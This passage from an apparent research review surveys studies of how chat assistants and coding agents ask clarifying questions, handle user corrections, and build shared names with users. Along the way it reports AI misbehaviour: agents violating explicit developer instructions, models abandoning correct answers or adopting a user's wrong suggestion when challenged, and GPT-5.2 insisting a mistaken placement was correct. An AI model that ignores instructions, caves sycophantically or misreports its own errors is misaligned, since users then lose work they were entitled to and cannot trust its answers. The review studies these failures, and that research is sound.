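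Shaikh and colleagues describe early failures as having "rippling effects", and a wrong assumption left in the conversation could spoil later replies. But some requests are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if no failure caused the next. If 30% of conversations were hard, with a 35% chance of a correction at every turn, and the rest were easy, with a 2% chance, the overall chance of a correction would be 12%. After one correction it would be 31%, because the conversation would then be more likely to be a hard one. These proportions are made up, but they reproduce the WildChat figures almost exactly.

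Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found a similar pattern between sessions. They studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands on their own. After a session with a visible breakdown, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. A difficult project would explain the difference just as well as a lasting misunderstanding. Either way, an assistant could treat an early correction as a warning and check its assumptions more often for the rest of the conversation.

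### How many requests call for a question

Whether 2% is too few questions depends on how many requests need one. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland took 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for their 2024 paper *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. A model classified more than 23% of the requests as severely underspecified, meaning they left out something a good answer depended on. One example asks for places to park near 72nd Street. Many people would answer that with a short list, so the threshold for "severely underspecified" may have been low.

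Herlihy and colleagues compared possible replies by how useful they are and how much effort they require from the user. Asked whether an outfit suits an event, a chatbot can refuse, answer "Yes, it is!", hedge with a long list of considerations, ask one short question about the clothes and the dress code, or ask more than three questions. GPT-4 mostly answered directly, even when a request was severely underspecified, though it hedged and asked questions more often as more details were missing. In simulated recommendation tasks, prompting models to ask when important details were missing gave users better results, but the benefit disappeared as requests became more complete. However, the simulated user was set up to answer whatever the model asked, and the study used the length of the replies as a proxy for the user's effort. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that models tend to answer directly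 because they are trained on judgments of single replies, which a later section discusses.

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, to test whether models ask at the right time. To choose the requests, they trained a model to forecast what the user would do in their next turn. The forecast uses only the user's message, on the theory that some requests are so vague that the user will have to come back whatever the assistant says. An assistant scores well on the benchmark by acting before the user has to.

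| Forecast for the user's next turn | Example request | Reply that scores | Average for seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses a failure | A prediction for a Blackburn Rovers match | Clarification request | 2.0% |
| Deals with uncertainty | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarification request | 3.1% |
| Advances the conversation | A heading for a digital marketing agency | Follow-up question | 1.6% |
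| None of these | Converting one data type to another in Rust | Neither | 96.1% |

The seven models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and averaged 23% overall. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27%, and GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini each scored about 25%. Shaikh and colleagues note that random choice would score 33%. A program that never asks anything is a more useful comparison. It would score 24%, getting every task in the last row right and all the others wrong. The models behaved almost exactly like that program, so the benchmark shows that they hardly ever asked but gives little evidence of how well they would choose when to ask.

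The labels are a weak point. The forecaster has an AUC of 0.61, meaning it ranks a message that led to a given act above one that didn't 61% of the time (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Shaikh and colleagues kept only the requests it had forecast correctly and with the most confidence, so the labels are better than 0.61 suggests. But a correct forecast only matches what one user did after one reply from an older GPT model, which doesn't establish that a question would have helped. Someone who asks what causes tailbone pain may want the list of causes first, and a model that gives a good list scores zero.

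The follow-up row is even harder to defend as a test of mutual understanding. A model that writes a good heading for the marketing agency gets no credit unless it also asks a question. *Generation Space Size* (2025), which reuses the RIFTS requests to study ambiguity, treats the requests in this row as leading to successful conversations and counts only the first two rows as signs of trouble.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested a remedy. They instructed the model to ask for clarification when their forecaster predicted trouble, and to include a follow-up question when it predicted that the user would ask for more. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54%. This shows that even a small model can ask questions when told to. It is weaker evidence that the questions came at the right time, because a forecaster trained in the same way helped choose the labels, so the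 score partly measures how well two similar forecasters agree. The test also had no users to judge whether the questions were helpful or annoying.

### The same requests, newer models

No RIFTS scores appear to have been published for models from 2026. The nearest substitute comes from Potts and Sudhof, who gave the 2,000 single-exchange WildChat requests to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The share of replies with some kind of failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

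In the comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.6, models labelled 39.5% of the original replies as answering without clarifying, and 21.7% of the new ones. Silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, but replies that delivered too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have asked more questions, or it may have worked out more often what people meant. It may also have sometimes covered several interpretations at once where the older models would have picked one, which would explain the rise in excess material. Users would then have fewer wrong guesses to correct but more to read. The test can't measure that effect because no users read the new replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that supplied the labels, and it may have judged its own replies leniently.

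### When coding agents stop to ask

A coding agent can work for many minutes on a wrong guess before anyone notices, so a well-timed question is more useful than in an ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

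Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 35% it offered a choice between approaches, and in most of the others it asked for test results, a password or similar access, or approval to go ahead. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order for the same product, using logs that open-source developers published between January and September 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it was writing. Baumann and colleagues call the low share of questions surprising in light of Anthropic's report.

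The two groups of users differ, and the definitions may too. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification is a tool that pauses the work and shows the user a menu of options. If the count covers only that tool, it leaves out questions the agent typed at the end of a reply, which Anthropic's broader category of stops would include. Counting those questions could reverse the order, so it is hard to tell from these two sources whether agents or users step in more often.

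Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of trouble. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. New users more often approve each action before the agent takes it, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users let it run and step in when they see something wrong. They may still do less supervising overall, because they approve fewer actions individually.

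Users push back far more often after the agent has finished, in about 46% of prompts according to Baumann and colleagues. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 18% repair rate in the older chat logs, because it includes reports that the code doesn't run and changes of mind ("on second thought, skip the tests"), which don't have to involve a misunderstanding. The labelling is also less certain than the agreement between people suggests. Two people sorting the prompts into four types reached a kappa of 0.83, but the model that labelled the full dataset agreed with the human labels on whether a prompt was pushback at all only 79% of the time.

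Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 breakdowns between September 2024 and April 2026, in data that include some of the same sessions. In 27% of the breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the request had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. Asking for clarification would have been the obvious remedy in such cases, but they make up only about 12% of all the breakdowns.

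Developers seem to do nearly all of the correcting. Only 9% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution, and of those, 91% ended after the developer objected and 3% after the agent corrected itself. But the method almost guarantees a lopsided result, because Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent at some point. This excluded mistakes that agents caught before anyone complained. The fall in breakdowns per user turn between February 2025 and April 2026 is more informative because the method stayed the same, although the mix of products and users changed.

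The most common breakdown, at 38%, was an agent violating an explicit instruction. Asking more questions would do little to prevent this, since the developer had already said what they wanted. In some of these cases, the instruction was to stop asking for confirmation.

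## What happens when the user corrects the assistant

In the older chat logs, users corrected a model's reply in 18% of their turns. How much work a correction takes depends on how the assistant responds to it. If one short message fixes the problem, a wrong guess is a minor nuisance. If the assistant repeats the mistake, or fixes it and then makes it again a few turns later, the user can end up doing more work than the answer was worth.

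A repair goes through five steps. The assistant can do part of the work at each step, and the user has to do the rest. The table shows these steps for the shop owner's question about the best month.

| Step | What the assistant can do | What the user must supply if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble source | Notice that "best" could mean revenue or profit | A request with no gaps in it |
| Signal | State its assumption: "December, by revenue" | A check of the reply against the table, then an objection |
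| Diagnosis | Work out which assumption caused the objection, or ask | The exact point that went wrong: "I meant by profit" |
| Correction | Answer again, by profit | The right answer, found some other way |
| Later turns | Go by profit again when the owner asks about the worst month | The same correction again, or a new chat with everything explained from the start |

### Noticing the problem

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,511 math word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. An unanswerable problem might be to work out how many rolls a baker has left after starting with 40 and selling some. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model ("DeepSeek" below). GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Mistral 7B date from 2024,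 so much of this is already out of date.

The models got 85% to 98% of the answerable problems right. On the unanswerable ones, they correctly declined to answer in 18% (DeepSeek) to 45% (Phi-4) of replies. Most of the other replies gave a number.

Some of those wrong replies did mention that something was missing, including 70% of Claude's and 42% of Phi-4's. When the two sets of figures are combined, Claude gave a wrong answer with no warning to about 18% of unanswerable questions, and DeepSeek to about 38%. These are rough estimates, because the program that looked for warnings was right only 75% of the time. The instructions also told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have pushed them to give an answer.

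A reply that gives a number and names the missing fact counts as a failure in this test, but it is much better for the user than a bare number. The assistant has already noticed what is missing, so the user only has to supply it.

### "Are you sure?"

After each first answer, Lachenmaier and colleagues tried three challenges, each in a separate copy of the conversation. The vaguest was "Are you sure?" The second was more specific, repeating the model's answer and asking whether it was correct. The third, "Shouldn't it be 36?", proposed a different answer that was always wrong. The models produced 76,665 replies to these challenges. Ranges in the table span the results for the three challenges.

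| Model | Wrong answers that mentioned the problem (unanswerable) | Wrong answers kept after a challenge (unanswerable) | Right answers dropped after a challenge (answerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 73–77% | Under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 43–48% | 2% |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 77–92% | 0–3% |
| DeepSeek | 53% | 44–51% | 31–43% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | About 40% (first two challenges) | 8–37% |

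GPT-4o mostly kept its answers, whether they were right or wrong. It corrected only about 5% to 10% of its wrong answers, no matter how specific the challenge was, and suggesting 36 barely made it more likely to say 36.

DeepSeek changed its answers far more readily. On answerable problems it fixed 62% to 70% of its mistakes, which sounds good until one counts the right answers it gave up. Since 95% of its first answers were right, it had many more of those to lose. After a plain "Are you sure?", it dropped a right answer more than ten times as often as it fixed a wrong one. (Lachenmaier and colleagues also report overall accuracy after a challenge of 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for Mistral on these problems. That is lower than the rates in the table allow, so one set of figures is probably off. If the lower figures are correct, both models did even worse.)

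Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally kept its answers to answerable problems but often accepted the user's suggestion on unanswerable ones. When the user suggested 36, it gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable problems, about 200 times as often as after the other challenges. The other figures imply that in at least 500 of these cases it had first said, correctly, that the problem had no answer. Some of these changes could be defended because a user who proposes an answer to an incomplete problem may know the missing fact, but it would be more useful to ask for that fact.

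Both habits leave the user to check the answer independently, which is work the assistant was supposed to save. Correcting an assistant that refuses to change its answer is mostly futile, since the user still has the wrong answer after the second reply. If the assistant changes its answer too easily, correcting it is unsafe, because the change is very little evidence of which version was right, and a user with a mistaken hunch may get it confirmed. Users also can't learn one habit that works everywhere, since the same three words have such different effects on different models.

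Asking "Are you sure?" about arithmetic is a narrow form of repair, though. It gives the model no new information, whereas "No, I meant by profit" tells the assistant what the owner wanted. The model should recheck a sum and keep its answer if it was right, since the result doesn't depend on what the user believes. But only the owner knows what "best" meant, so the assistant should accept that correction at once. A model could resist changing its sums and still take that kind of correction well, and this experiment can't show whether GPT-4o does.

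### Finding what went wrong

When a user objects to an answer, the assistant knows that the answer was wrong but not which earlier assumption made it wrong. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m.", which the assistant records as before 6 p.m. Every flight it then proposes will be at the wrong time, but when the user says no, the assistant can't tell from that alone whether the problem is the time or the price.

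Their method, called Loci, goes through the results the user might have wanted and works out which of the recorded assumptions would rule each one out. The probability that assumption *i* is wrong is

*c*(*i*) = Σ *b*(*x*) × *r*(*i*, *x*), summed over every possible result *x*

where *b*(*x*) is the probability that the user wants *x*, given the conversation and the rejection, and *r*(*i*, *x*) is 1 if assumption *i* rules out *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant has recorded a departure time, a price limit and a wish for a nonstop flight. After the rejection, it puts 70% on flights that only the departure time rules out, 20% on flights that only the price limit rules out, and 10% on flights that both the price limit and the nonstop condition rule out. The departure time then has a 70% chance of being wrong, the price limit 30% and the nonstop condition 10%. The total can exceed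 100% because several assumptions may be wrong at once.

The assistant drops an assumption that is very likely wrong, asks about one that is merely suspect ("Did you want to leave before 6 p.m.?") and keeps the rest. Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of 20 Questions in which the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 42 further turns if it started over, 20 if it checked its assumptions one at a time, starting with the latest, and 8 with Loci. Checking the assumptions that Loci ranked highest also took 41% fewer turns than checking the ones the model itself picked as likely mistakes.

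Starting again takes much less effort when the user has little to repeat. In tasks built from the MultiWOZ bookings, restarting took 3.2 turns, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Loci also needs a list of everything the user might want, and a user who doesn't change their mind. No such list exists for an essay, but an assistant helping with one could still name the assumption it suspects is wrong, so the user wouldn't have to find the mistake.

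### Getting a better answer

The shop owner's "No, I meant by profit" identifies the misunderstanding, so the assistant only has to act on it. *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on corrections like this. In one example, a user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, gets "Elsa", and explains that they meant the younger sister. Crowd workers wrote corrections of this kind, called third-position repairs, for 3,305 ambiguous questions. The study then compared the model's answer after a correction with its answer to the same question worded clearly from the start.

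The two answers matched only 11.7% of the time, or 31.9% when the prompt included ten examples of corrections. Some of the failures were due to strict matching, which counted "Ministry of Information" and "British Ministry of Information" as different answers, but many of the answers really were different.

GPT-3 did much better when it only had to rewrite the original question to fit the correction. When it was given ten examples, two of the researchers scored its rewrites 4.56 out of 5 for avoiding the misunderstanding. So it could often work out what the user meant and still fail to answer accordingly. The test is too old to show how current assistants would do.

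When the assistant understands the question but has the facts wrong, the user may have to supply the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) took trivia questions that four models kept getting wrong and added one sentence of evidence to the conversation. The models recovered in 90 of 111 cases when the sentence contained the answer, and in 20 of 330 when it didn't. On questions the models had consistently got right, a sentence without the answer cut their accuracy to between 30% and 78%. A user who mentions a half-remembered but relevant fact may therefore make the answer worse.

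### Making the correction last

Even a successful correction saves little work if the user has to repeat it. *PersonaForge* (2026) examined agent sessions and found that more than half of the corrections it sorted by type were about lost context.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on whether models retain what users tell them. The experiment split 600 complete requests for code, database queries, math and other tasks into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one fact per turn.

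Laban and colleagues found that 15 models scored 39% lower on average when a request arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Listing the same pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Over ten attempts at each request, the score on a good run fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on those early answers after the user had supplied the missing information.

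The simulated user never says "No, I meant...", so this is only a partial test of repair. A real user who objected to a wrong assumption might help the model recover sooner. But the scoring favored the models, because each conversation got the score of its best answer. This gave a model several tries in a conversation but only one when it was given a single message (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the later version of the paper).

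Laban and colleagues also tested what happens when the user repeats everything. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the user gave the facts one at a time. A final message restating all of them raised that to 77%, but the model scored 91% when given the same list in a new chat. Even after the user restated everything, the earlier conversation lowered the score by 14 points, so starting a new chat would have worked better.

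The assistant's own earlier replies seem to make it harder to correct. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, gave models clues about a video one turn at a time, then deleted the models' earlier replies and asked for the final answer again. Accuracy rose by 2 to 12 points in all six models they tried this on. When they inserted a wrong guess into the chat history instead, accuracy fell by 2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 29 for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. A wrong answer may therefore keep influencing the assistant for the rest of the chat even after the user corrects it, and how strongly depends on the model.

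### Newer models

Laban's paper won an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues write in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (2026) that the award committee discussed the paper's use of dated models but judged its conclusions still relevant. Later tests mostly support that judgment. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on newer models and found that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

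Other researchers have found smaller losses on different tasks. In the full video test of 18 models, GPT-5.4 kept 82% of its single-message accuracy when the clues came one at a time, Grok-4.3 kept 92% and o3 kept 94%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that looked up documents before answering. Their scores fell by 11.7% on average when questions were split across a conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest, lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, but its results varied much more from run to run. Some of the average loss came from the search step, because the split questions often turned up worse documents.

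These smaller numbers don't prove that models have improved, since the tasks differ. Only the repeat by Laban's team makes a direct comparison, and it shows a modest gain. But the results for Gemma and o3 show that a large drop isn't inevitable.

All these tests use simulated or scripted users, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' follow-up questions to doctors. GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the opening question to 59 on the next. Some follow-up questions may simply be harder. Without a version that puts everything in one message, we can't tell how much of the fall that explains.

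The Decoder reports that the researchers advise users to start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong, ideally after asking the model to summarize all the requests so far. The summary saves typing, but the user has to check it, because any misreading in it will look like an instruction in the new chat.

Starting a fresh chat also helps less when the assistant keeps notes between conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested ways to undo a claim that an agent had saved to its memory. Taking the claim back in conversation worked less well than telling the agent to edit its notes. Even after two turns of explicit editing instructions, about three quarters of the saved claims remained, and failures in later chats had fallen only from about 36% to 30%. A user of such an agent would have to check the notes to be sure that a correction had lasted.

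## Building shared names for things over a conversation

When two people remember what they have already agreed on, they can start to use shorter names for things. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a patient at home who first asks the nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle, but after a week of care just asks for "back meds". Psychologists call this convergence on the same words lexical entrainment. The agreement behind it is a conceptual pact, a temporary understanding between two particular people about how to see a thing and what to call it. A convention in the strict sense belongs to a whole community and lasts longer, though many AI researchers use "convention" for both.

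*From partners to populations* (2021) models why such names get shorter. The speaker weighs how much a phrase tells the listener against the effort of saying it. At first the speaker doesn't know whether "ice skater" or "one leg up" would be enough, so it is safest to say both. Each time the listener picks the right figure, the speaker grows more confident that either half would be enough. Once a short phrase is as informative as the long one, the speaker chooses it because it takes less effort to say. In the paper's simulations, the speaker tends to keep using whichever half they happened to use first.

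Extra words take an AI model almost no effort, so in this account it would shorten a name only if it considered the user's effort in reading.

Shared names give the clearest measure of whether joint effort is falling. In ordinary chat logs every request is different, so a drop in words or questions may only mean the later requests were easier. When the same two partners discuss the same objects several times and each object has a known right answer, researchers can see whether the pair gets equally good results with less work. They have to check accuracy and consistency of wording as well as length. Shorter messages don't save effort if they cause more mistakes, and when a short name keeps changing, the listener has to work out each time whether it still means the same thing.

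### Sorting baskets with GPT-5.2

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tangram task for text chat, using pictures of baskets. The director described 12 baskets in sequence to the matcher, who also had a few decoys. Each pair did four rounds, keeping the same roles and the same 12 baskets, but in a new order each time. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

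| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy | Words per round | Turns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% at first, over 90% in round 4 | About 450 at first, falling by about 75 a round | Falling by about 4 a round |
| Person and AI | 22 | Lowest of the four pairings at first, then no improvement | The most of any pairing, with no reliable fall | The most of any pairing, falling by about 6 a round |
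| AI and person | 17 | 85% at first, falling by about 15 points a round | About twice as many as the human pairs at first, with no reliable fall | About as many as the human pairs at first, with no fall |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% at first, 77% in round 4 | 1,355 at first, 1,384 in round 4 | 29.5 at first, 28.4 in round 4 |

(Zeng and colleagues give exact word counts only for the AI pairs. The 450 for human pairs is an estimate from their statement that AI pairs used about three times as many.)

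Only the human pairs reliably improved while putting in less effort. By the third round, one pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and the matcher had supplied part of the name. Another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only someone who had been there could identify.

Pairs in which a person described baskets to an AI used the most words and turns, but the person's own descriptions explain little of that. These people used only about 100 more descriptive words than people describing baskets to another person. Much of the rest seems to have come from the AI repeating descriptions and asking for confirmation. In one sample exchange about a rabbit-shaped basket, the person typed 12 words and the AI typed 45, including a question about whether the rabbit had little feet. The AI didn't need to ask, because the basket was already distinctive enough. By the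 third round, the pair had developed a routine in which the person adapted to the AI by adding "with feet" to the description, and the AI stopped asking.

Counting grounding acts would give the AI credit for those questions, although they mostly added work. The prompt was partly responsible for them. Under it, the AI director had to encourage the matcher to confirm each placement, and the AI matcher had to draft a question for every basket, even when only one fit. But a pair of AIs without most of these instructions still used about 1,000 words a round.

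One person matching baskets to an AI's descriptions had to tell apart two very similar ones, and over two rounds asked about the band below the rim, light rings on the body and a zigzag pattern. These questions helped the matcher choose correctly both times. In the third round, the AI described the wrong basket, one with a cat's face, and the matcher just typed "done". In the fourth, it described a basket the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, the AI replied that the placement was correct and moved on. Zeng and colleagues report that some people who began by asking such questions seemed to conclude that the AI was not a capable partner, and gave up. People matching for an AI rated the improvement in their collaboration at 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.9 for those matching for a person.

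Describing the wrong basket is an error in tracking the task rather than in agreeing on a name. The matcher couldn't have fixed it by asking better questions, because only the director could see which basket came next.

The model might have kept better track if it had reasoned before replying, but Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning off to keep the chat at a conversational pace. In small follow-ups between two copies of GPT-5.2, with at most two runs per setting, pairs using low, medium or high reasoning all got 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right in the last round. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of growing common ground in these runs because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that starts with 11 right has almost no room to improve. The word counts are better evidence for their conclusion, since the reasoning pairs still used 1,134 to 1,809 words in the last round. Reasoning seems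 to have helped the models keep track of the baskets without making them any briefer.

### When an AI is as brief as a person

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether telling the model to be brief would solve the problem, as it should if length were the only cause. They used GPT-5 and a set of 10 tangrams, each of which came up once in each of five blocks. On each turn, the director sent one description, and the matcher chose a figure without being able to ask anything first. Both then learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles.

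| Pair | Accuracy, first block to last | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the last block |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |

People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so the mixed pairs took more effort from the human side too. In human pairs, 68% of the descriptions only said what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, compared with 5% between two copies of GPT-5. The copies mostly listed triangles and diamonds, sometimes adding a comparison.

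In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. It might first call a figure a "leaping dancer" and list its shapes, then later say only "leaping dancer". The mixed pairs' messages became about as short as those between people, and their accuracy rose slightly. But the mixed pairs still made significantly more mistakes than human pairs and reused less of each other's wording. People thought the briefer AI was human in 59% of cases, which is consistent with random guessing.

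Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. A person who sees a bird where GPT-5 sees a dancer gets little help from a shorter message. The ban on questions may have made the problem worse, since a confused matcher could only guess, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Human pairs reached 93% under the same rule, and mixed pairs in the basket study did badly even though they could ask as many questions as they liked.

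An unfamiliar short name can be more work for users than a long description, because they may have to send another message to find out what it refers to. The human pairs were able to use six-word descriptions because they had first found out which words the other person understood.

### Why pairs of AIs gave opposite results

The two studies' results differ most sharply when AIs talk to each other. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99% accuracy on tangrams, while two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% on baskets. Researchers from both teams then ran a joint follow-up, reported in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 five-round sessions of the basket task between copies of GPT-5.2 or of the newer GPT-5.5.

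In half the sessions, the models received an "implicit" prompt to be concise but informative. In the other half, the director received an "explicit" prompt to make descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use one or two words in later rounds.

| Model | Words per round, implicit prompt | Words per round, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | About 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | About 173 |

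With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 settled on names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". By the fifth round, it was describing all 12 baskets in about 33 words and repeating its earlier wording exactly, and its accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 lost some accuracy as it shortened its descriptions and ended at 92.5%. With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.5 was also much briefer than GPT-5.2, though it kept giving full descriptions and routine confirmations.

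In the follow-up, Zeng and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the earlier studies to the prompts. The prompts explain whether the models shortened their descriptions, but not why accuracy trended in opposite directions, because accuracy was high with both prompts and the tangram players had also used long descriptions unless told otherwise.

A likelier cause is whether the models could look back at earlier pictures. In the first basket study, the models kept the earlier conversation but not the pictures, so they could reread a name without seeing which basket it had referred to. The follow-up kept the pictures, marked with the matcher's right and wrong choices. It also corrected a confusing line in the original prompt, which told the models that feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets" even though the same 12 returned every time. The follow-up made these changes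 in all its sessions, so it can't show how much each helped.

Two AIs that reuse the same words may not be adapting to each other, because two copies of a model are likely to describe the same picture in much the same way. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by building artificial pairs, matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair that was describing the same figure at a similar stage. Both speakers in an artificial pair have talked about the figure before, but not with each other, so any shared wording that comes from a pair's own history should mostly disappear.

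For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For copies of GPT-5 using high reasoning, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. This comparison could miss a small amount of adaptation by the models, because their turns were about eight times as long as people's, and a turn that long will nearly always share some wording with another description of the same figure.

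Description length is better evidence. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the models used about 90%. People would say "the batman" where a model wrote "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The models had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions, because each figure came up fewer than twice on average and a session ended early if the director gave away a figure's label. But people already used fewer words the second time they described a figure.

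The jump from 56% to 99% in the tangram game is harder to explain by shared habits, because two copies of GPT-5 that understood each other from the start would not have begun at 56%. They must have learned something from the feedback, even though they did not use fewer words. But *TRACE* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% on tangrams over six rounds, while AI pairs using five leading models formed no comparable conventions.

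GPT-5.5 seems to be the newest model with published results in this kind of game. The follow-up tested it only with copies of itself, so it is unknown whether a human partner, who may see the basket differently, would understand "bunny red eye".

### Asking less when there is more to ask

When people can't see a partner's work well, they usually make up for it by talking more. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested whether people do the same with an AI in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). A helper, who could see a finished pattern, told a worker which 4 of 24 pieces to use and where to put them. The 40 participants each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, as either helper or worker. The helper could see the worker's progress in half the sessions and had only the chat in the rest.

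Pairs solved fewer puzzles without the shared view, but they didn't use more words to compensate. When a person helped an AI worker without seeing the pieces, the AI asked for clarification less often and the person made fewer repairs than when the helper could see them. Neither group got more accurate from one puzzle to the next.

The chats suggest two reasons why people stopped trying. First, GPT-4.1 often didn't answer their questions. One worker placed a piece and asked "is that right?" The AI replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking which piece the worker had placed and where. Second, the AI didn't retain corrections. Another worker told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction for the same piece in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked less over time because asking had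 helped so little.

Another, simpler explanation for the missing repairs is that a helper who can't see the pieces doesn't know when one is in the wrong place, so nothing prompts a correction. This could produce much of the difference even if the AI answered every question well. The experiment had no human pairs for comparison, but in the earlier human study that inspired it, people without a shared view confirmed more, asked more questions and described things in more detail.

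Two partners can therefore ask fewer clarifying questions either because they understand each other better or because one of them has given up. These can look the same in a chat log. Here we can tell them apart by the puzzle results, because better understanding should have led to fewer errors.

People picked up some of the AI's vocabulary. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it referred to pieces by identification numbers that only it could see, and some people adopted them, typing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This saved typing, but people had to remember which number meant which piece or ask the AI for a list. The AI used most of the phrases that people used for pieces, plus many that people never took up. It kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

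### Teaching models to shorten

Hua and Artzi had already tested five models from 2023 and 2024 and found this split between understanding short names and using them. When people shortened their descriptions, GPT-4 followed them almost as well as a human listener did. When the models were the speakers, none became more efficient without being told to, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on.

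Hua and Artzi tried progressively more specific prompts. Telling the models to give no more information than the listener needed made GPT-4 and Claude somewhat briefer, but they kept changing their wording. Telling them to shorten every message had a similar effect. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude produced short and stable names only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and stick with whatever worked. Such a prompt suits a game with four pictures but would be a poor general rule for an assistant, since users often need a fuller explanation later.

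Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained the habit into two small open models instead. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned more than once and built about 21,000 preference pairs. The training favored the character's shorter phrase for a repeat mention, but the original long one for a first mention so that the models wouldn't use shorthand nobody had heard yet. The models also learned to insert a special marker before any repeat mention.

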